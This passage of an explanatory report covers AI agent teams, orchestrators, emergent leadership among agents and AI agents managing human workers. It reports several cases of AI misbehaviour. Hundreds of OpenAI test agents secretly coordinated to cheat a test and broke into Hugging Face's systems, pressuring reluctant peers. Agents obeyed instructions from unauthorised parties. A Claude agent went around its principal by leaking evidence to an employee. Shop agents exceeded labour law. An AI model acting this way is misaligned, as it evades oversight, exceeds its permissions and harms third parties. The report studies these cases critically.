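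Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. Consistent with this, the table shows that the orchestrated team did worse on all three types of task where the single agent was above 45%. But the orchestrator clearly helped on only one of the three types below that level. The exact threshold is uncertain because it comes from a statistical term that the researchers treat as only suggestive once they account for results on the same benchmark not being independent. Their full model explains just over a third of the variation in performance, but it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they had held back to test it.

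Larger teams also spend more of their effort on coordination. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the number of turns, or rounds of reasoning, that a team of n agents takes:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

This gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, while a single agent averaged 7.2. The researchers conclude that, with a fixed budget, each agent in a team of more than three or four has too little left to reason with. Moonshot's swarms can be much larger because Moonshot limits how long a job takes rather than the total work.

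Customers with hard jobs will often pay for more computation, so it is also useful to compare systems that use different amounts of it. Gao and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, alone and as an orchestrator that could choose sub-agents from several small models. Its average score was 23.8 out of 100 alone and 33.1 as an orchestrator. On questions about collections of more than 24 documents, orchestrating raised its score from 16.1 to 40.4, probably because each sub-agent had to read only part of the collection. On downloading batches of files, its score fell from 40.1 to 34.3, even though the files were easy to divide up.

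The same tests showed that running more sub-agents at once doesn't always save more time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents in parallel, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time while running a moderate number. An orchestrator can lose the advantage of running sub-agents in parallel if it waits unnecessarily or gives two of them the same work.

A strong orchestrator can't make up for weak sub-agents. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in web research, teams with strong sub-agents and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with the reverse. For this kind of work, a company should spend on stronger sub-agents before a stronger orchestrator.

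### Does a team need a manager?

An orchestrator assigns tasks to other agents and judges the results. A team could separate these two jobs, and two experiments from 2026 examine them one at a time.

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) compared ways of assigning work in more than 20,000 runs with 4 to 256 agents. The tasks were invented business problems, such as planning a company's move to a new security system, and a language model scored the answers. In one arrangement, a coordinator read the task and gave every agent a role, then they all worked at once. In another, the agents took turns in a fixed order. Each agent read what the earlier ones had finished, then chose its own role or declined to take part.

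Taking turns worked better than using a coordinator. With sixteen agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, taking turns scored 0.875 out of 1, compared with 0.767 for the coordinator, a 14% advantage. With DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, the advantage was about 12%.

This is weaker evidence against orchestrators than it looks. Dochkina's coordinator made one plan and never saw the results, so it couldn't send work back or reassign it. Its agents had only the plan, while the agents that took turns could read one another's finished work. The latter may have done better because they had more information, not because they had more freedom. In a smaller trial, agents that all chose their own roles at the same time, knowing only which roles they had taken in earlier tasks, scored lowest, at 0.503, compared with 0.640 for the coordinator and 0.724 for taking turns.

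Dochkina argues that only strong models benefit from choosing their own roles. In a separate comparison, this freedom raised Claude's score by 3.5% but lowered GLM-5's by 9.6%. Yet GLM-5 also gained 12% from taking turns, so the effect must depend on the arrangement as well as the model. Teams of 256 agents gave no better answers than teams of 64 and cost 4.6 times as much. About 45% of the agents in the largest teams did not take part. Taking turns is also slow, because the sixteenth agent has to wait for the other fifteen.

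In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) tested the other job, judging the results. The task was similar to the cargo-bike report. Teams of five agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager) wrote business reports on 43 gaming laptops, using each laptop's specifications and customer reviews. Two teams with the same models, tools and worker instructions reported on each laptop. One team's manager could reject work and order a revision, up to twice, while the other's could only comment.

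The teams whose manager could only comment wrote slightly better reports than the teams whose manager had authority. A panel of five language models rated their reports 4.72 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 4.62 for the others, and rated their writing a little clearer. Giving the manager authority also made the reports 34% slower to produce and increased token use by 51.5%.

The drafts show that the problem arose during revision. The writer's first draft was about as good in both teams. When the manager ordered a revision, the writer typically kept 88% of the text and added hedging words such as "may" and "could". The final reports in these teams had 53% more hedging words. In 11 of the 43 runs the manager never ordered a revision, and those reports were no worse than their counterparts.

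By Dahl's measure, the manager had power over the writer. When told to revise, the writer almost always produced a new draft, and only one of 34 drafts came back unchanged. But this power over the writer didn't give the team the power to write a better report than it could without the manager.

It is less certain how much worse the reports became than how much extra they cost, since the cost doesn't depend on anyone's taste. The judges often disagreed. Two people who compared 20 of the pairs preferred the team without authority in 21 of 39 choices, and one of them leaned towards the team with authority. Counting words like "may" also doesn't separate evasion from honest caution, which can be appropriate in a market report.

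Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager should be able to send work back only for problems it can verify, such as a missing section or a false claim. This is sensible, but their experiment didn't test it. All but one of the 86 reports got every specification right, so the managers had almost no factual errors to catch.

### How teams go wrong

Agents that work together can all settle on the same idea too early. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, call such an idea an "idea basin", because a team that slides into it tends to stay there. They tested ways to avoid this on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a research-level mathematics benchmark, using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Independent agents solved 35% of the problems, and a team of four solved 57%. When the researchers organised the work in phases, so that the system explored alternatives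 and a team checked each promising answer, the system solved 78%.

These percentages correspond to 8, 13 and 18 problems. The sample is small, but the result suggests that how a team is organised can matter about as much as having a team at all. It also fits the pattern in Kim and colleagues' results, since the independent agents were failing most of the time and had a lot of room to improve. Lattimer and colleagues designed the phases themselves, using research on human organisations, so the experiment shows that good organisation helps, but not that an AI orchestrator would have come up with it.

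The best structure depended on the task. In another of their tests, the same ten agents worked either as one group or as separate teams, and the better structure for a task gained up to 13 percentage points. Lattimer and colleagues also point out that agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Agreement among ten copies about the size of the cargo-bike market is therefore much less reassuring than agreement among ten analysts.

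Errors can also pass from one agent to the next. If an instruction goes through five agents, and each has a 95% chance of passing it on correctly, it will arrive intact only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If a check catches and corrects half of the errors at each step, that rises to about 88% (0.975⁵).

Kim and colleagues found that checks do help. They estimate that errors were amplified 17.2 times when agents worked separately and nobody compared their results, but 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These figures estimate how much extra work the errors caused, not how many answers were wrong. Teams failed at whole tasks only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The orchestrator was particularly good at catching omissions. Agents forgot a fact they had already established in 8.3% of cases under an orchestrator, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents.

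But an orchestrator can't catch its own errors. If it misreads the owner's request, it will check each chapter against that misreading and approve them all. Agachan and colleagues cite the largest study of failures in agent teams, in which Cemri and colleagues attribute most breakdowns to poor specifications and misalignment between agents rather than to a lack of supervision.

A sub-agent could stop such an error by objecting to the instruction, but it often won't, because the instruction falls within its zone of indifference, the range of orders it carries out without questioning them.

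Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the idea of an "authority gradient" from aviation, where a large gap in rank or experience can stop a junior crew member from speaking up. The senior person may also overestimate what the junior one knows and explain too little. Both problems could arise between a strong orchestrator and a weaker sub-agent. The laptop reports provide some evidence of the first, because the writer softened its claims even though it would have lost nothing by ignoring an order from the manager.

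Sub-agents that questioned ambiguous requests could catch some of these errors, but each question takes time, and an agent that asked about everything would be useless. Asking makes the most sense before a mistake becomes hard to correct.

### When is direction worth its cost?

Even where an orchestrator helps most, a team can need more turns per success than a single agent. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, single agents took an average of 7.2 turns per task, and orchestrated teams took 27.7. If those averages hold for financial analysis, where the orchestrator helped most, the team solved many more problems but needed about 44 turns for each success, compared with about 21 for the single agent. On the Minecraft tasks, the same calculation gives about 98 turns for the team and 13 for the single agent.

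Developers also report high costs. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that its teams of agents used 15 times more tokens than ordinary chats. Better organisation can reduce these costs. Early in 2026, Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, ran a large swarm that worked on building a web browser from scratch. That July, *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compared Cursor's old and new swarms on rebuilding the database program SQLite. The new swarm coordinated better and achieved similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

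Whether an orchestrator helps the owner of the bicycle company depends on the chapter. Collecting prices from 200 dealers is a good job for one. The dealers' websites can be read independently, there are too many for one agent to read easily, and the orchestrator can check a sample of the prices. The same is true of collecting safety rules from a dozen countries, although mistakes there are more serious, so the results deserve a second check.

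The final recommendation on whether to enter the market, however, should be written by one agent that has read everything, because it depends on all the other chapters at once. Splitting it up would mean compressing those chapters into messages and losing some of the detail. If the orchestrator sends the draft back, it should name a specific fault, such as a price that doesn't match the dealer's website. Asking only for a "stronger" recommendation would probably use more tokens and return much the same text with a little more hedging.

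The right way to divide work among agents will also change as models improve. Kim and colleagues tested models from 2025, and a newer agent may be able to do alone what once took a team. But an owner who can get a market report from one agent may start asking for a report on every market in Europe, with a supplier and a price for each, and that larger job can be split among many agents.

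## Do AI agents take charge of others without being told to?

In the teams described so far, a person or company usually decided how the agents would work together. In July 2026, hundreds of agents at OpenAI organised themselves without anyone deciding how they should. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity and intended each to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. They were trying to cheat the test, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

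OpenAI let three outsiders study what had happened, two from the AI evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent made itself the coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments.

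### How one agent became the coordinator

An agent other than the coordinator started the message board. That agent was stuck on a task it had concluded was impossible, and its first message asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

About ten hours after the board opened, another agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget, so it could keep working for longer. It asked for the founder's notes. The founder wrote in its reasoning that the newcomer "can take over research", and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects.

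So the newcomer had time and a good overview of the work. It chose to delegate rather than work alone, writing in its reasoning, "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything" (the bracketed words are the investigators' paraphrase). It also complained of "too many duplicate efforts". By early that afternoon it had sent 31 assignments. In one of the first, it suggested that another agent take certain parts of a problem while it took the rest, so that they wouldn't duplicate work. An orchestrator splits jobs in the same way, but the newcomer had to write "please take" to agents that were free to ignore it.

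Wijk and colleagues estimate that the coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. These figures are rough because they compare counts made in two different ways. Even when the coordinator's share was highest, other agents sent roughly four out of five assignments, so no single agent was ever in charge of the whole board.

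### How command spread

Agents that accepted an assignment often delegated parts of it. In a random sample of 30 agents, the investigators found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator, an agent that nobody had appointed. Because the sample is so small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 17% and 48%.

The coordinator also delegated the job of finding workers. Some experiments could ruin an agent's chance of passing its own test, so the coordinator told long-running agents to recruit others for them. The recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and tried to persuade them to take the risk. Some recruits hesitated, and the messages they received could be insistent. One message said that the agent's sacrifice would save hundreds of others and ended "please honor commit".

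The coordinator appointed some of the project owners, with mixed results. One line of experiments had stalled. The coordinator gave it new owners and had them recruit volunteers, and the agents then obtained part of the information they wanted. Another owner had to find out why the agents' workspaces kept restarting. It tried many approaches but made little progress, and a different agent eventually built a working system to monitor the restarts.

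The agents also needed rules for things they shared. An agent could post a "hold" to ask the others to leave something alone, or a "veto" to stop a plan. In one case, an agent's file disappeared and the agent didn't respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to replace the file, because only the owner was supposed to change it. The teammate looked up what another agent had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and uploaded its copy when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. In another case, an agent asked whether to email a researcher outside OpenAI for access to some data. Another agent vetoed this on ethical grounds, and the first seems to have accepted that.

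These rules depended on agents reading their messages and choosing to comply. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. Another found that somebody had changed a shared file it had put on hold. Any agent could also post under any name, and on 13 July one admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action. That day, 19 agents adopted digital signatures to prove who they were and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

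Agents other than the coordinator led the break-in at Hugging Face. One made an important breakthrough on 11 July and quickly became one of the main coordinators of the break-in. It and others assigned agents to separate "lanes". Early the next morning, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the board had ended their runs. By then, the eleven agents that the analysis ranked as the break-in's most important coordinators had all stopped. The effort shrank, partly because it had produced little that the agents could use, but on 13 July another agent was coordinating what remained.

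### Why did the others comply?

Nobody had given the coordinator any authority. *MasDrift* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether teams of agents stay within what their user has permitted. Under its rules, an agent that delegates can pass on or narrow the authority its user granted but can't create more, and agreement among agents doesn't count as permission. By those rules, the coordinator had no authority over the other agents, no matter how many of them accepted its assignments.

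Many of the agents probably complied because they shared the coordinator's goal. Agents with impossible tasks all stood to gain from a general way to cheat, and many were already working on the projects that the coordinator assigned. They were fairly likely to do such work without being asked, so by Dahl's measure the coordinator had less power over them than the number of assignments suggests. Its contribution was often to decide who would do which part.

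The investigators also had AI agents classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the break-in during its busiest hour, with more than one reason possible per agent. Ninety-seven wanted information about how the test was scored, 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, but the gap between 97 and 25 is large enough to suggest that most agents had their own reasons to join.

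The agents that joined reluctantly are better evidence of power-over. One had promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task. It reasoned, "We should obey collective", but later tried to postpone the experiment for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, and it apparently decided to go ahead. It probably would not have done so without that pressure. However, it also believed it had already spoiled its chances at its own task, so it had less to lose by obeying than it seems.

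Training may explain much of the rest. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If so, they may have treated an assignment on the board much as a sub-agent treats one from its orchestrator. The investigation did not cover whether this happened.

Models also often follow instructions from parties with no right to give them. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) measured how agents responded to an instruction from someone other than their task's author. In runs where the agent read the message, GPT-5.6 Sol acted on it and reported success 68.5% of the time, Claude Opus 5 63.9% and GPT-6 Astra 29.4%. The agents were told never to ask for confirmation, which may have raised these figures, but they could have finished the original task or stopped and explained why. For some models,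 the zone of indifference (the range of orders they accept without question) therefore includes instructions from parties other than the task's author, and a would-be coordinator could often direct these models just by posting instructions where they will read them.

### How far can we trust this account?

The incident is a single case with unusual conditions. A shared problem led many of the agents to look for help, and most of them were copies of the same model, which may be why they could understand one another's extremely terse messages. The investigators found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The agents reached some milestones that a lone agent probably couldn't have, but during the period studied they never found the general method of cheating they were looking for.

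The findings are also harder to trust because AI agents did most of the analysis. The investigators had six days and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed large trees of sub-agents. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators found errors in it that they had missed for some time. They warn that the AI summaries may exaggerate how well the agents in the incident coordinated, which is the question here. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

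The quoted messages and reasoning are more reliable than the percentages, because the investigators read many of them directly. These quotes establish that one agent decided to delegate and that others took its assignments, but they are much weaker evidence about how often this would happen.

### Do leaders appear in experiments?

The closest comparison is an experiment with ordinary tasks. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents a shared forum but no roles and no manager, and any agent could have started giving orders. The agents, which mostly ran on the small model Qwen3.8-27B, worked for 12 hours on problems such as speeding up a program or writing a formal proof.

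Agents gave one another instructions, but few took charge without being told to. Of 707 runs, 149 contained at least eight instructions to a named teammate, and in only five of those, one agent gave most of the instructions throughout the run. In one run, a single agent gave 31 of the 56 instructions.

The agents in Wang and colleagues' teams may have had little reason to accept a leader. Teams in which one agent assigned the work did worse than teams without a manager, and every agent in a team had the same task and the same amount of time. At OpenAI, the coordinator had a larger budget than the founder and inherited the founder's notes. This difference in resources could explain why a leader appeared at OpenAI and seldom in Wang's teams, but so could the model, the size of the group or the kind of task, which also differed.

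A much larger study, *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026), found that activity becomes concentrated even when nobody gives orders. It analysed about 98,000 runs in which groups of 8 to 512 identical agents worked on about 400 tasks in coding, planning, reasoning and question answering. Most of the agents ran GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The researchers connected the agents in seven ways, from a chain, in which each agent deals with its neighbours, to a network in which every agent can reach every other. In the basic instructions, agents were told to build on useful work and correct errors, but they were not told to delegate.

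The table shows how unequally the agents shared the work. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all agents contribute equally and approaches 1 when one agent does everything.

| Agents in the group | Share of the work done by the most active 10% | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17% | 0.20 |
| 32 | 21% | 0.25 |
| 128 | 23% | 0.31 |
| 512 | 29% | 0.39 |

The first row is hard to compare with the others because a tenth of eight agents is less than one agent. The trend is clear from 32 agents upwards. In the largest groups, an agent in the top tenth did about three times its equal share on average.

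Venkatesh and Cui explain this by the way agents choose what to work on next. Each step in a run produces a "claim", such as a proposed answer or a correction, and other agents can build on it. The chance that an agent picks claim i is

P(i) = xᵢ^β / Σⱼ xⱼ^β

xᵢ is the number of earlier steps that built on claim i, and the sum covers all the claims available. If β is 0, every claim is equally likely to be picked, while a β above 0 means that claims with more earlier steps are more likely to be picked. For GPT-4o-mini, the researchers estimate β at 0.16, which makes a claim with 100 earlier steps about twice as likely to be picked as a claim with one (100^0.16 ≈ 2.1). The advantage is mild, but an agent whose claim gets it early can keep it for the rest of the run.

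This can happen without any agent wanting influence or being better than the others, although the formula can't rule out a role for quality, since a claim may attract work simply because it is good. It doesn't require a central position either. With GPT-4o-mini, the most active tenth of agents did 32% of the work both when all messages passed through a central agent and when every agent could reach every other. In a chain, they did 17%.

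But an agent can do much of the work without directing others. In the groups with a built-in hierarchy, the most active tenth of agents did only 21% of the work, a smaller share than in the fully connected groups, which had no hierarchy. An agent at the top of a hierarchy may write little and still decide a great deal. The study therefore shows how some agents could become prominent, which might help them lead, but it doesn't show that they led.

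It also found that agents seldom merged their work, which is an important part of an orchestrator's job. In small groups, they made about 21 merges for every 100 steps that opened up new work. In the largest chains of work among 512 agents, they made only seven. Adding a rule that forced a merge once too much unmerged work had piled up raised task success by 2% to 12%, depending on the task and the network. The busiest agents evidently weren't doing enough merging on their own.

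Smaller experiments add limited evidence. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) describes runs of about an hour with 9 to 25 agents, in which agents imitated some peers more than others before any ranking existed. The wording of the prompts, or the order in which they listed the agents, could have caused this. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) built leaders into the design. In one setting, groups scored 205.9 for welfare with an elected leader, 166.1 with a fixed one and 128.9 with none. But groups with a fixed leader survived in 53% of runs, compared with 80% for groups with no leader. A leader can therefore help a group of agents, but how the group gets its leader seems to matter.

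### A disposition to command or a useful role?

An agent disposed to command would tend to take charge even when this didn't help with its task, and would try to stay in charge. If coordination is instead a role that some agent happens to fill, leadership should go to whichever agent has the time and information, and pass to others when circumstances change.

The OpenAI incident fits the second description better. Most of the 1,200 agents were copies of the same model, yet only a few became important coordinators, and many newcomers joined a project already under way. The founder of the board handed its work to an agent with more budget. A different agent became central to the break-in because of a breakthrough, not seniority. The original coordinator sent some assignments for that effort, then seemed to stop pursuing it once the results didn't help with its own goal, though its run ended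 soon afterwards and it may just have run out of budget. This fits Dochkina's view that an AI agent's role is a function the task calls for, which the agent can drop without losing anything.

However, the role was filled only because one of the many agents that could see the duplicated work decided to direct the others. Nobody had asked it to, and the test didn't give it permission. That is a limited disposition to delegate when delegating looks useful. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't appear in every model or every situation, and training to collaborate may have strengthened it in OpenAI's models.

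An experiment could separate the two explanations better than reading more transcripts. Researchers could put identical agents on a shared forum, give one agent, chosen at random, a larger budget and a file of notes, and see whether it takes charge more often than the others. Halfway through, they could move the extra budget to another agent. If leadership moved with the budget, the role would explain most of what happened. If the first agent kept giving orders after losing the extra budget, that would suggest something closer to a wish to command.

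Even a limited willingness to delegate could cause trouble for the owner of the bicycle company. Suppose one agent is writing the cargo-bike report, another is paying suppliers, and both can write to the same shared folder. The report agent needs a paid market study but has no credit card, so it leaves a note asking the other agent to buy the study. If the other agent complies, the report agent has gained the use of a credit card that the owner never gave it, even though it had no interest in being in charge.

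## Can an AI direct people?

The report agent could have left its note for the company's bookkeeper instead of for another agent. The bookkeeper might then have bought the market study because the owner had told the staff to follow the agent's instructions, because the agent had offered to pay for the favour, or because the note's reasons were convincing.

In the first case, the owner has lent the agent some authority. The bookkeeper obeys it, as anyone obeys a manager, because refusing could mean losing the job. Refusing is easier with savings, a union, labour law, another job offer or an owner who listens to complaints. An agent that relies on payment has power only over people who want the money, and a freelancer with other customers can turn it down. An agent that relies on persuasion needs neither authority nor money, but the bookkeeper can check its argument, ask a colleague or ignore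 the note.

### Software as a manager

Employers began delegating authority to software well before they had agents. Algorithmic management is the use of software to do some or all of a manager's work, such as allocating shifts, setting targets and rating workers. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In the United States, 90% of firms had at least one such tool, against an average of 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. The table shows the share of firms with each type of tool.

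| Country | Tools that instruct | Tools that monitor | Tools that evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 25% | 32% | 11% |

These figures don't measure AI use specifically, because the survey counts any software that does part of a manager's job, even if it only records working hours. *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI* (Desmarais, 2025) gives a much lower figure for workplaces where algorithms or AI make decisions that affect employees.

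Firms are more willing to let software assign work than to let it punish workers. Across all six countries, only 14% of firms had a tool for sanctioning poor performance, while 23% had one for rewarding good performance. Most systems assist managers rather than decide for them, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). In the OECD survey, 60% of managers thought the tools improved their decisions, partly by giving them more autonomy.

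But 27% of the managers who used the tools reported that people couldn't follow the software's logic, and 28% reported that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. A manager who can't tell why the software gave a worker a low rating has little basis for overruling it. The software may then make the decision in practice, even if a person formally approves it.

The evidence on how workers are affected is weaker, because the OECD surveyed their managers instead. Even so, 27% of those managers said workers' physical and mental health was inadequately protected. The European Parliamentary Research Service found that work often becomes more intense. Some workers may not know that software sets their targets, which would make those targets hard to challenge. UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management*, a union survey of about 1,400 European workers, concluded that one in three was uninformed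 about what was directing them.

### From a vending machine to a shop with staff

An agent that runs a whole business needs much wider authority than a scheduling program does. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an early trial with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses. A version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's office and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling things below cost.

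In the second phase, the researchers gave Claudius newer models, better tools and an AI "chief executive" called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it. The shop began to make a profit, possibly in spite of Cash. Anthropic points out that Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer helped more than giving it a boss.

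Claudius had almost no authority over people. A human had to approve its purchases, and humans stacked the shelves. When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Claudius backed down when another employee pointed out that it had no right to hire anybody.

In April 2026, Andon Labs gave a Claude agent called Luna a company credit card, a budget of $100,000 and instructions to open a shop in San Francisco and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired two full-time workers. Another agent, Mona, ran a café in Stockholm. When the café needed a barista, its lead agent advertised the job, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers without human help, according to Fortune (2026).

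Both agents were lenient. Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* ("I really want AI to replace my boss, right now, immediately", 2026) reports that they approved all 26 requests for leave. One of Luna's workers asked for a day off to attend a friend's graduation, found that nobody could cover the shift, and offered to work after all. Luna insisted that the worker go, and the shop stayed closed that day. Mona offered one applicant a higher wage than the applicant had asked for. Luna also let an employee who was saving for a car work every day in May, although local law forbade working seven days in a row, and Andon Labs had to intervene.

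Staff sometimes corrected their AI boss, Mona, which made them more useful to it than employees who followed every instruction would have been. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas later put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

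### Did an AI fire somebody?

One of Luna's employees was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's own handbook called for a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days. The employee was on time for only 26% of shifts, so by Dahl's measure Luna's power over the employee's punctuality was at most 0.26.

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that its AI store manager, Luna, had fired a worker, the first case of an AI firing a person that the lab knew of. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the handbook had disappeared from Luna's memory. Luna acted only after the lab told it to search for the rules and consider whether the employee was the right fit. Even then, it recommended a formal warning, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. It agreed to a dismissal after a staff member told it that the worker had already received warnings and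 prompted it further. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) explains that people at the lab then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Accounts differ on what Luna had done earlier. Stan mentions months of warnings and extra training, while Huxiu counts 27 late arrivals among the staff and no formal warning. Both accounts can be true if the warnings were informal. Either way, the lab had more influence over the dismissal than Luna did, since Luna had left the matter unresolved for weeks and changed its recommendation when people prompted it.

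Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other models. The most advanced ones also chose dismissal, and weaker ones hesitated more. If the replays included the lab's prompts, they show that a model will agree to a dismissal once somebody raises it, but not that it would notice the problem on its own. The lab's co-founder Lukas Petersson expects the leniency to fade because developers increasingly train models to be "more ruthless and follow goals".

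The shop lost almost $40,000 in about five months, according to InternetUA's *ШІ вперше звільнив людину* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on reporting by *Time*. The article quotes Felix Carson, a worker who found the arrangement nauseating but stayed because he needed a job. Luna's authority over Carson therefore depended on wages that Andon Labs guaranteed. If the lab had told the staff to ignore Luna, Luna would have kept very little of that authority.

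### Marketplaces where agents hire people

An agent with money can look for workers outside its own company. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets agents hire people for deliveries, photographs and other errands. Workers list their skills and hourly rates, and the agent pays them in cryptocurrency once the job is done, as Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* explains.

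RentAHuman claims more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), but sign-ups don't show how many people have done work through the site. Landes reported in *Rent-a-Human* that when the site claimed over 70,000 people, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. One job, collecting a package from a post office for $40, attracted 30 applicants but remained undone. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing.

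Those reports date from the site's early days. The company's profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, describes more recent work, including data collection and an AI-managed laundromat, but doesn't include the number of completed jobs. So far, the site has shown that many people are willing to take orders from an agent for money, but not that agents can get much work done this way.

Thirty applicants for one errand would also give the agent a strong bargaining position, because if one refused, it could ask the other 29. A worker can refuse for moral reasons only if they know what the job is for. Somebody paid $20 to photograph a back door may not know that another person is being paid to open it. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) warns that criminals could use an agent on such a marketplace to recruit accomplices, which they once had to do through dark-web forums or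 personal contacts.

### Do people obey machines?

The best-known experiments on whether an AI can direct people predate modern AI agents. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier and colleagues at the University of Manitoba had 27 people rename computer files by hand for up to 80 minutes. When participants wanted to stop, either a human experimenter or a small humanoid robot urged them to continue. With the human, 86% kept going to the end, while 46% did with the robot. The robot had less authority than a person, but almost half of the people it directed still did a pointless job because it told them to.

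Robinette and colleagues found higher compliance in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). They set off a fire alarm in a smoke-filled building, and all 26 participants followed a robot guide, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. The participants probably thought the robot knew the way out, so the result is better evidence of trust in a machine's information than of obedience to its commands.

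People who have to live with a machine's decisions may behave differently from volunteers in a laboratory. *The rise of the bot boss* (Hill, 2026) describes a study that analysed weeks of public debate over whether to approve ClueBot, a program that judged edits to Wikipedia and sometimes overruled the people who made them. Contributors objected, and its developers refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions. Unlike Carson, who needed the job, these contributors had no wages to lose, and they could argue in public.

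Persuasion could matter most when an agent has lost an argument with the people in charge. In a simulation described by The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026), a Claude agent failed to persuade a fictional chief executive to act on a safety problem, then gave the evidence to a junior employee and encouraged her to raise it outside the company. Because the employee was also fictional, the simulation shows that an agent may try this, but not how often a real person would agree.

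### Who is the employer when software gives the orders?

Software can't sign an employment contract or owe wages, so legal responsibility falls on the person or company behind it. Andon Labs formally employs the staff of Luna's shop and would have been responsible for the illegal month of shifts. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic’s vending machine became an AI café in just 12 months* reports that labour authorities in Sweden scrutinised the café.

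The employer is harder to identify on RentAHuman. It could be the platform or the company that deployed the agent, or the worker may be self-employed. Courts usually ask who controls how the work is done. Someone hired for a single errand looks like a contractor, but if an agent dictates every step and requires a photograph after each one, whoever deployed it starts to look like an employer.

The European Union's 2024 Platform Work Directive presumes that people who work through a digital labour platform are employees if the facts show that the platform directs and controls them. Under the directive, only a human may decide to dismiss them or close their accounts, and they can ask for an explanation and a human review of important decisions. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law.

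Other workers in the EU have narrower protection under its general data protection law, which restricts decisions made entirely by software if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the law allows such decisions under a contract or with the person's consent, that person can demand human intervention. The restriction would probably not have covered Luna's dismissal of the late employee, even in Europe, because people reviewed it. A worker's protection therefore depends largely on whether the reviewer has the time, information and authority to overrule the software.

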